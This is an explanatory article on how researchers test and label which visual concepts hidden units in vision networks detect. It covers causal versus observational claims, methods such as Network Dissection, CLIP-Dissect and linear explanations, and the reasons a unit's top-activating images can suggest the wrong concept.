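# Testing whether a hidden unit in a vision network detects a human-recognisable concept

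## What does it mean for a hidden unit to detect a visual concept?

A vision network is a program that turns the pixels of an image into an output, usually a score for each category, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". In between, it computes layers of numbers, called hidden layers. Nobody chooses what these numbers stand for. Training adjusts the network's weights until the scores come out right, and the hidden layers end up computing whatever helps with that. Researchers often try to work out afterwards what the numbers track, and their answers tend to be claims like "this unit detects dogs' snouts" or "that one detects car wheels".

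In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without giving it any labels for objects. Many of its hidden units seemed to respond to particular objects, such as lamps, buildings or people, though 115 of the 256 units in one late layer did not. Paid workers named each unit after looking at the 60 images that activated it most. Network Dissection and later methods automated this step.

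Researchers have argued about whether hidden units that respond to recognisable concepts should be called "detectors". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that some people in the field took meaningful units almost for granted, while others thought the known examples were mistakes. They attributed part of the problem to language, because people had no clear way to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that merely correlates with the object. So it helps to define "detects" before looking at any results, and that requires knowing how the numbers used as evidence are produced.

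### From an image to activations

A convolutional network applies small sets of weights at every position in the image. Each set produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the local pattern fits the weights and low values elsewhere. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) depicts a layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. In the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions, or 43,264 numbers for a single photograph.

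Researchers average the values in a channel's grid or take the largest one to get a single number for how strongly the channel responds to the whole image. Some networks already compute the average. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, averages each of its last 2,048 channels and computes all its category scores from those averages.

Each grid position has a receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, and this region grows from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the receptive field in a late layer of their network was 195 pixels wide. When they covered up small patches of the image, they found that a region about 72 pixels wide mattered in practice. A high number at the position of a dog's nose can therefore also depend on the eyes and ears.

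The vision transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the base model. It adds one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 patch vectors and one class token. Every layer updates each vector using all the others, a step called self-attention. The final state of the class token serves as the network's summary of the image. Because self-attention mixes information from across the image, a number stored at a background patch may have little to do with the background.

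### Units, concepts and labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that gives a single number, called its activation, for an input. A unit can be one neuron, one channel, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.6 times neuron 12 plus 0.8 times neuron 40. Many papers use "feature" for all of these, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces this loose usage to a disagreement about which of them researchers should study.

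The most popular kind of unit at present is the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write h for the vector of activations at one patch. The autoencoder computes a much longer vector z and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b₁)),  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are learned. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z is one SAE feature, and only a few are active for any patch.

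Ordinary neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues generated images to activate it and saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all three. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope that each SAE feature will track only one concept.

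One concept can also have many units. Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units for dogs, plus several for parts of dogs, in a single layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with many dog breeds. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) accordingly distinguishes searching for a unit that matches a given concept from searching for a concept that describes a given unit. A claim like "this unit detects snouts" usually comes from the second kind of search.

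A unit's activation is continuous, but "detects" suggests a yes-or-no answer, so many tests set a threshold. For example, "unit 489's activation is at least 2.1" is true of some images and false of others. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for tying units to image regions, calls such a statement a predicate. Researchers choose the threshold, and raising it can make a unit that responds to many different things look selective.

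Here, a concept is a visual property that people can recognise and name, such as "beak" or "striped". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the word more broadly, to include information in a network that people have no words for. A label is a word or phrase someone proposes for the concept a unit detects. Even a good label leaves out detail. For example, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions several units in one network that all look like floppy-ear detectors but differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

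### Four claims about a snout unit

In the slides for the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) discusses unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1, which activates strongly on photographs of dogs' heads. Olah asks how anyone would know that the unit is a dog-head detector rather than a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector of some fur texture found only on heads. Strong activation on these photographs is consistent with all three labels.

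Now suppose a researcher looks at a unit like this and announces that it detects snouts. The announcement could mean any of the following:

1. The unit is active when snouts are present, and inactive otherwise (the presence claim).
2. Removing the snout from a photograph lowers the activation (the removal claim).
3. A snout without the rest of the dog raises the activation (the snout-alone claim).
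4. The network's decision depends on the unit (the decision claim).

It's easy to slide from one to another, because for an ideal snout detector that the network relies on, all four are true. They are separate claims, though, and a toy example shows it. Assume that every photograph of a dog shows a snout, eyes and fur, that other photographs show none of these, and that activations are either 1 or 0. Here are five units somebody might build:

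| The unit is active for | Dog photograph | Same photograph, snout painted out | Snout alone on grey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a snout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fur | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a snout and eyes together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a snout or eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a snout with no fur in view | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first four units respond the same way to ordinary photographs, so the presence claim is true of all of them. The removal claim is false of the fur unit and of the snout-or-eyes unit, which does respond to snouts but is still activated by the eyes when the snout is removed. The snout-and-eyes unit passes the removal test but fails the snout-alone test. The last unit never responds to a real dog, but it does respond to a snout on a grey background.

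The removal claim can also hold when the presence claim fails. For example, a unit that responds only to black snouts in profile is inactive for most snouts, but painting out the snout in a photograph that activates it lowers the activation.

Trained networks seem to contain units of these awkward kinds. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of SAE features that are active in nearly the same regions of nearly the same images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose together, rather than the open mouth one might expect. Another feature, "Despair", is active only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face, and its highest activation falls on a patch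 of empty floor. These last two readings rest mostly on attribution maps, heatmaps that estimate how much each part of the image contributed, so they illustrate how a unit could need a combination but don't settle what those two features detect.

The decision claim is about the unit's effect on the network's output, which the other three claims don't cover. In a network whose last step is a weighted sum, a unit contributes its activation times a weight to each category's score, so a perfect snout detector contributes almost nothing if its weights are near zero. More generally, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a concept off the activations, can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output.

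A unit can be active on an image without being needed for the network's prediction. For each image, Geng and colleagues added up the units' contributions, starting with the largest, until the sum gave the network's original prediction. In one vision transformer, a certain unit passed its threshold in 78.1% of the images of one category but was among the units added in only 10.0%. A unit left out of the sum may still contribute to the prediction, but the units with larger contributions were enough without it. A unit can also affect the decision without detecting the concept being tested. If the fur unit has a large weight for "Labrador", the decision depends on it even though it doesn't detect snouts.

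Two papers can both report that a unit represents a concept but have tested different things, because published definitions differ in which of these claims they include. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common working criterion that covers only the presence claim, which is that the unit's activation can correctly classify inputs by the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a language-model neuron for "blue", which must be active on the word, stay near zero otherwise, and change the model's output when manipulated. The last requirement adds a form of the decision claim.

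### Observation and intervention

The presence claim is about what goes with what in a set of images. The other three are about what would happen if somebody changed something. Causal inference has a compact notation for the difference. Write E[...] for an average, and compare

E[activation | snout present]  with  E[activation | do(snout present)].

The left-hand quantity is observational. It is the unit's average activation over the images that happen to contain a snout. The right-hand quantity is the unit's average activation after an intervention that puts a snout into every image and leaves everything else unchanged.

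Suppose the fur unit is now tested on a less tidy set of 1,000 images. Of these, 200 contain a snout, and 180 of those show fur. Among the 800 without a snout, 40 show fur (cats, perhaps). The unit's average activation is 180/200 = 0.90 when a snout is present and 40/800 = 0.05 when it is absent, so it looks like an excellent snout detector. But adding a snout to every image that lacks one would leave the fur unchanged, so 220 of the 1,000 images would activate the unit, for an average of 0.22. Removing every snout would give the same average. The snout therefore has no effect on the unit's activation, despite the observed difference of 0.85.

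Fur is the confounder here, since it is the real cause of the activation and tends to appear with snouts. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same pairing.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)],

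and the same formula works with a unit's activation in place of f. They demonstrated the gap on images of single bars, training a network to tell horizontal from vertical. In one version 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network learned to ignore colour anyway: when the researchers flipped a bar's colour, the prediction stayed the same, so the causal effect was zero. TCAV, a method that scores how sensitive a category is to a concept using example images, gave colour an importance of 1.0, its maximum. The task is artificial, which is also why the experiment is convincing, since the researchers could change the colour and be sure that they had changed nothing else.

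With photographs, nobody can be sure that changing one concept leaves the others unchanged. A snout has fur on it, so painting it out also removes some fur. The answer may also depend on how one intervenes, since a snout pasted in from another photograph and a snout drawn by an image generator are different pictures.

A single average can also hide how the effect differs between images. Suppose that dogs' eyes appear in 190 of the 1,000 images. For the unit that needs a snout and eyes together, the formula gives an effect of 0.19, which looks small. Yet removing the snout switches the unit off in every image where it was active, and adding a snout to an image without eyes does nothing. The claim that removing the snout switches the unit off and the claim that a snout alone switches it on therefore need separate tests, on different images. Testing the claim about the network's decision requires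 intervening on the unit itself, by setting its activation to zero and checking whether the output changes.

### What a wrong label costs

Labels matter because people act on them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) warns that misleading descriptions of units lead people to misread what drives a network's decisions. Geng and colleagues single out the search for bias as a task where plausible but wrong image cues do harm.

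A wrong label on a unit can mislead someone checking whether a dog-breed classifier relies on backgrounds. If most of the Labradors in the training photographs stood on lawns, one of the units that contribute most to "Labrador" might respond to grass. If that unit is labelled "snout", the person would accept it as a fair reason to call something a Labrador and miss the reliance on background. If a unit labelled "grass" responds to yellow fur, the person might disable it, which would make the classifier worse at recognising Labradors without making it less biased.

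## How is a concept label first attached to a unit?

Workers hired by Zhou and colleagues named units by hand from each unit's top images (the ones that activate it most), but this is slow. Automatic methods run a probing dataset through the network, record the unit's activations, and look for words that match them. These methods differ mainly in where they get the words and how much of the activation data they use.

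### Network Dissection: comparing regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the first automatic method in *Network Dissection*. They needed images with the location of each concept already marked, so they merged five existing collections into one dataset, Broden. It covers 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 468 scenes, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to specific pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" (Broden ignores "left" and "front").

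For one unit and one concept, the method works like this:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every grid position. Set the threshold so that 0.5% of these activations exceed it.
2. Enlarge (upsample) each activation grid to the size of the concept's mask, which is the map of pixels that have the concept's label. Interpolation fills in the values between grid positions.
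3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged activation reaches the threshold.
4. Count the pixels that are both marked and in the concept's mask, over the whole dataset, and divide by the number that are in at least one of the two. This is the intersection over union (IoU).

Suppose 400 pixels are active, 600 belong to the concept, and 250 are in both groups. The union has 400 + 600 − 250 = 750 pixels, so the IoU is 250/750 ≈ 0.33. An IoU of 1 means the two regions coincide.

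The method repeats this for every concept and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues called the unit a detector if this IoU was above 0.04. They kept only the top label, even when several concepts passed this threshold.

The cut-off is low, since two regions of 500 pixels each pass it if they share just 39 pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the network that Network Dissection rates as most interpretable, only a small fraction of units get above 4%. But scores are low partly because the threshold leaves only about 0.5% of positions active. If walls cover 10% of the pixels, a unit that is active only on walls can't score much above 0.5/10 = 0.05, because most wall pixels are below its threshold. So a low IoU can mean that the label is wrong, or just that the concept takes up a lot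 of space.

A different experiment gives better evidence that the labels mean something. Bau and colleagues rotated one layer's activation space, replacing its 256 units with 256 random directions while keeping all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the cut-off were so lax that anything could pass, the random directions should have matched about as many concepts as the original units.

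The main limitation is Broden's vocabulary. A unit that tracks something absent from Broden gets a low score or the name of a similar concept. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The problem is worst in the first layer, where units respond to simple visual patterns that Broden has few words for. For that layer, raters accepted 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of the labels written by people.

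Masks no longer have to be drawn by hand. A 2020 version of Network Dissection got its masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects, but that model could outline only the kinds of object it was trained on. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a newer kind of segmentation model that outlines whatever the user names, so anyone can add "snout" to the list of concepts. The model gives each pixel the most likely concept on the list, and its mistakes can end up in the unit's label.

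### Logical formulas

A single word describes many units poorly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the IoU but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in a scene classifier got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Network Dissection had labelled another unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of up to ten concepts, which included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

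There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The search starts with the best single concepts, extends each one with every other concept, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats the process with those. This can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built an algorithm that always finds the best one within the usual restrictions on the form of formulas. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the beam-search formulas were not the best available, so some units have their label only because the search missed a better one.

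Allowing ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, but part of this gain is automatic and doesn't reflect better understanding. In the earlier example, the IoU was 250/750. Using OR to add a second concept that covers 100 new pixels, 80 of them active, increases the intersection to 330 and the union to 770, for an IoU of 0.43. Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU whenever the ratio of active to inactive pixels among the new ones is higher than the current IoU. If the IoU is 0.05, a concept can raise it even though 95% of the pixels it adds are inactive. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

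Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units along with their formulas and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Odd terms in a formula make it harder to decide whether a unit is polysemantic. Such a term could reflect a real second role of the unit, could be there only because it raised IoU slightly, or could stand in for a missing label. For example, one unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects seem unrelated, but all three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

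AND has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the formulas apply to single pixels. "Dog AND head" works well because it picks out pixels that have both labels. "Snout AND eye" picks out nothing, because no pixel is part of both a snout and an eye. So these formulas can't describe a unit that responds only when a snout and eyes appear in the same photograph. Mu and Andreas also left out spatial relations such as "above", though later researchers added relative position.

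Both Network Dissection and the original formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues found that changing this threshold changes the kinds of label units receive. Their method instead splits a unit's activations into five ranges and finds a separate formula for each.

### CLIP-Dissect: matching whole images to words

CLIP is a model from OpenAI that turns images and texts into vectors. It was trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so the similarity between an image's vector and a word's vector indicates how well the word fits the image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used it to label units without masks or annotated images. The method takes the network, any collection of images, and any list of words. Their usual list was the 20,000 most common English words.

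First, CLIP computes a similarity for every pair of image and word. Next, the network processes the same images, and the method averages the unit's grid to get one activation per image. Finally, it picks the word whose similarities best match the activations. The matching rule that worked best is a refinement of this score:

score(word) = log p(word | top images) − λ log p(word)

The first term is high if CLIP rates the word as a good match for the unit's top images. The second term lowers the score of words that also match the top images of many other units in the layer, and λ sets the size of this penalty. Without this penalty, a vague word like "animal" could be chosen for many units. In practice, only the top 100 images affect the score, and the highest-ranked ones count slightly more.

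The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours. But averaging the grid discards where the unit was active, so the method can't tell a part from the object it belongs to, or a pattern from the things that usually have it. It gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. The human annotators made the second mistake too. The method missed a unit for white backgrounds entirely.

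The winning word can name something that appears in none of the images used for labelling. Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on a classifier's output units, whose correct labels are known, using a set of small images that included no birds. The method still found the exact species for 22 of 59 bird units, apparently because pictures of things like dolphins and dinosaurs were similar enough.

### Letting a model write the label

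Someone has to choose the word list for CLIP-Dissect, and a list of single words can't express "grass near animals". Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, gave this description to a unit that was active on grass only when animals were nearby. Their method, MILAN, generates free text. They showed people the top images for about 20,000 units, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Then they trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit, the model takes the active regions of 15 top images and searches for a description that is likely for these regions but unlikely for units in general. The score has the same form as the one in CLIP-Dissect.

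MILAN can express relations and positions, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". It has trouble with things its training descriptions didn't cover. It labelled one unit "noodle dishes" when the human description was "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and it produced the label "athletes" when the highlighted region was the crowd. Hernandez and colleagues themselves call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

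Later methods use general-purpose models instead of training a special one. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which adds close-up crops of the active regions to the probing dataset and uses a captioning model to describe each of the images that activate the unit most. GPT-3.5 then proposes five labels for what the captions have in common, without seeing the images. To choose among the five, the method generates ten images for each label and checks which label's images activate the unit most. The label can be any phrase, but it is unlikely to include a texture that the captions never mention.

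*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a unit in a loop. A language model is given a list of concepts, with the unit's average activation on generated images of each, and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, the unit's response is added to the list, and the process repeats ten times. For one unit, the first proposal was "pool table", but images of "weightlifting", proposed in a later round, activated the unit more. A final step tries a broader label, in this case "physical exercise". On average, 25% of the concepts the loop found were missing from the predefined vocabularies. Agents such as MAIA also let a language model choose which experiments to run, including edits to images.

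Another recent change is to also show the labelling model images that do not activate the unit. For every top image, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, find the most similar image whose activation is below the unit's average. They give both sets to a model that accepts images as input and ask what is in the first set but not in the second. If the top images for a unit that detects cartons show cats sitting in cartons, the model might label the unit "cat". Adding pictures of cats without cartons makes "carton" a more likely answer. This only works if the dataset contains such pictures.

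### Linear explanations: fitting the whole range

MILAN labels each unit using 15 images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. So they proposed labels that predict a unit's activation on all images, such as "3 × dog + 1 × bear".

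To fit such a label, one first needs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely each concept is to be present in each image. Human labels can supply these numbers, and so can SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Write pᵢ(x) for the number for concept i in image x, and a(x) for the unit's activation. The method looks for weights w that minimise

Σₓ (a(x) − Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(x))² + a penalty on large weights.

The penalty pushes most weights to zero, but usually leaves too many concepts for a readable label. A second step builds the label one concept at a time. Each time, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops when the label has ten concepts or the improvement gets too small.

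This can reveal roles that the top images don't show. One ResNet-50 unit activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and its label includes "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski". At lower activations, it responds to dog-like animals. Linear explanations also did best overall in a human study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

A weighted sum can't represent a unit that responds only when two concepts appear together. If a unit doesn't respond to a snout alone or to eyes alone, both weights should be zero, but then the sum is also zero for a whole face. The fit also can't separate concepts that always occur together. If every image has either both a snout and fur or neither, then "4 × snout", "4 × fur" and "2 × snout + 2 × fur" all predict the same activations.

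### One snout unit, six labels

These methods often give the same unit different labels. For one early unit in ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng list "snorkeling" from CLIP-Dissect, "veined" from Network Dissection and "fluorescent blue and green objects" from MILAN.

The same can happen with a body part. Imagine a unit that responds to dogs' snouts and nothing else, and a list of concepts that has "dog" and "head" but not "snout". Across the probing dataset, 400 pixels are active, all of them on snouts. Dogs cover 10,000 pixels, of which 2,000 are heads, and people's heads cover another 3,000. The IoU is then 400/10,000 = 0.04 for "dog", 400/5,000 = 0.08 for "head", and 400/2,000 = 0.20 for "dog AND head". The first two labels in this table follow from those numbers, and the others are invented but plausible:

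| Method | Label | Why this one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network Dissection | head | best overlap among single concepts |
| Compositional explanations | dog AND head | excludes people's heads |
| CLIP-Dissect | puppy | fits the top images as wholes |
| MILAN | animal noses | people described similar regions this way |
| Describe-and-Dissect | dogs facing the camera | the captions have this in common |
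| Linear explanations | 3 × dog + 1 × bear | weaker activations on bears' snouts count too |

(For the last row, the unit would also have to respond a little to bears.)

Each of these labels correctly describes an association between the unit's activations and the images that the method used, but the activations are associated with the dog as well as with its snout. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* describes labelling from a probing dataset as forming a hypothesis by observation, one that inherits the dataset's biases. Describe-and-Dissect and *LINE* try their candidates on generated images, but a generated picture of a snout will usually show the dog too. "Head" and "puppy" are competing guesses about what causes the activation, and a higher IoU or a better fit on the same photographs can't show which guess, if any, is right.

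## Why can a unit's most activating images suggest the wrong concept?

Researchers still usually start with a unit's top images when they label it. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the existing approach to SAE features is to have a model write a label from each feature's top images. Oikarinen and colleagues write that perhaps the most common way to evaluate an existing label is to ask raters whether it fits the top images.

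Concept bottleneck models have a layer in which each unit is meant to track a concept that the developers chose in advance. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) trained such models on three datasets, picked five of these units at random from each, and displayed the three images that activated each unit most. They concluded that the images closely matched the intended concepts.

They also ran a user study in which 25 people rated how well labels fitted, but these people also judged from top images, five per unit. Another check compared the model's heatmaps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 photographs. It didn't rely on top images, but it used a version of the model whose concepts were just ImageNet's category names. In a case study, the model had mistaken a traffic light for a parking meter, and raising the activations of two concepts, including "a flashing light", around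 the traffic lights corrected the prediction. This is evidence that the decision depends on those units, but it doesn't show whether they detect flashing lights.

Top images can mislead for several separate reasons, and fixing one of them often leaves the others in place.

### Concepts that appear together

Suppose a probing dataset has 200 photographs of dogs' heads. Of these, 190 show both the eyes and the snout, 6 show only the snout (hair covers the eyes, say), and 4 show only the eyes. A researcher looks at the 20 images that activate a unit most, and all 20 show eyes and a snout. The labels "eyes" and "snout" fit them equally well. Only the ten odd images can decide between the two:

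| The unit responds to | 6 images with only a snout | 4 images with only eyes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a snout | active | inactive |
| eyes | inactive | active |
| a snout and eyes together | inactive | inactive |
| a snout or eyes | active | active |

The researcher could easily miss all ten images that show only one of the two parts. If the unit detects snouts, it is active on 196 images, the 190 that show both parts and the six that show only a snout. If its 20 highest activations fell on these at random, the chance that none of the six was among them would be 52%. The chance would be higher if clear frontal views, which show both parts, activate the unit most. Looking at the top 50 images instead of the top 20 would mostly add more images that show both parts. A wrong label can be accurate even on the whole set, because "eyes" correctly predicts whether a snout unit is active for 190 of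 the 200 images, or 95%.

Gu and colleagues describe an SAE feature that is active on birds' tails. Its top images suggested that it detected pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose, the tail's prominence, or the bird's flight. When the researchers increased the feature and turned the network's activations back into a picture, the tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature responds to colour.

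They also measured how much different kinds of evidence help by showing GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, evidence about a feature and asking it which of two new images activated the feature more. The two images were similar overall but had very different activations, and guessing would be right half the time. On one set of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw the feature's top images, and 73.0% when it also saw images with low activations. Adding pictures made by decreasing and increasing the feature raised this to 74.8%. Low-activation images can help for the same reason as the ten odd dog photographs, since some of them may show one candidate concept without the other, though many will show neither.

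Showing only the most activating patches of an image solves part of the problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this because SAE features in early layers are often active in only a few patches, sometimes just one, which makes the whole image uninformative. Cropping removes anything that appears elsewhere in the photograph, but a patch of feathers still has both a colour and a texture, and the unit could be responding to either.

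Mislabelling a unit because two features often occur together can cause harm in medicine. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a hypothetical network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, with a unit labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If most of the pneumonia cases came from that hospital, the unit's top images would show both the opacity and the markings.

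### Only the highest activations are visible

Two units can have the same 20 top images and behave differently on the rest of the dataset. Top images don't show what activates a unit moderately, or how many images of the concept they suggest fail to activate it.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, for which 59 of the 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarch images, so those 59 were less than 5% of them. The other monarch images produced activations across the whole range, including 72 that produced exactly zero. Gale, Martin and colleagues call the 98% share of monarchs among the top images the unit's precision. Oikarinen and colleagues call the same kind of share recall, because they ask how well a label predicts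 the unit's activations.

The researchers used only photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, so the network recognised those 72 butterflies while this unit was inactive. The researchers think the unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. This is compatible with the top images but is a much weaker claim than "this unit detects monarch butterflies".

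Oikarinen and Weng included moderate activations when they evaluated CLIP-Dissect, sampling images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for the units that seemed easiest to interpret. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but images from the wider ranges started to show quite different concepts. Labels for simple properties such as colours fitted the wider ranges better.

A unit's highest-ranked images can show different things partly because the dataset has too few images of any one concept. If a dataset has 1,000 equally common categories, each makes up only 0.1% of the images, so even a perfect detector of one category will have other things in the rest of its top 5%. Labelling the unit with that category can still be right if those other images barely activate it. But if they activate it half as strongly as the top images do, the label leaves out most of what the unit responds to,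 because there are so many more of them.

The lower activations seem to matter, since the top images account for very little of a unit's effect on the network. In the same work on linear explanations, Oikarinen and Weng also found that the images causing lower activations are often very different from the top ones and can't be reliably predicted from them.

### The top images depend on the dataset

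Every dataset has 20 images that activate a unit most, even if none of them activates it strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model, so the inputs were sentences instead of images. The researchers ran four collections of text through it and looked at the ten sentences from each collection that activated a unit most.

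For unit 221 in the last layer, the most activating sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and reported historical events, while those from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have had a convincing label. The researchers studied 25 randomly chosen units and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four collections, including these three.

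"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the datasets and partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset covers a narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. As a check, the researchers also tested random directions, which nobody would expect to have a meaning. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for single units, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a unit was special.

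This may not carry over to vision. In a vision network, Bau and colleagues found detectors for far fewer concepts among random directions than among the original units. Their result doesn't conflict with that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at ten top sentences, because Bau and colleagues compared activations with labelled regions over a whole dataset.

Labels for vision units also depend on the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled the units of one scene classifier twice with Network Dissection, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. 123 units got a label that passed the cut-off with both datasets. For about half of them, the two labels were very different (60 by the count in the main text, 69 by the count in the appendix). Unit 239 was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal,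 and unit 257 was "tent" or "bus". Other pairs of labels agreed well, such as "plant" and "potted plant" for unit 9. Network Dissection assigns labels by IoU, not by looking at top images, but it also uses only the highest activations in whichever dataset it is given.

These units may be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different role. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue against this because only 7 of the 69 units passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 for both concepts. But this check can miss concepts that are rare in a dataset. If a unit is active at 0.5% of positions, a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the unit is active on every instance of it. A concept can also be much rarer in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. A unit that responds to both horses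 and pool tables could therefore fail the test for horses because the dataset has hardly any. Both labels might instead stand in for a shape that neither dataset has a label for.

Labels can also change when the kind of image stays the same. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an experiment that drew 100 random resamples of one probing dataset, Pascal, and used each to label units of ResNet-50. The labels from Network Dissection were fairly stable, while those from CLIP-Dissect varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering". Resampling is a useful check for labels that depend on a few images that happened to be in the dataset. But every resample contains only Pascal images, so a label can stay the same across resamples and still be wrong for other photographs.

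### One concept can hide the others

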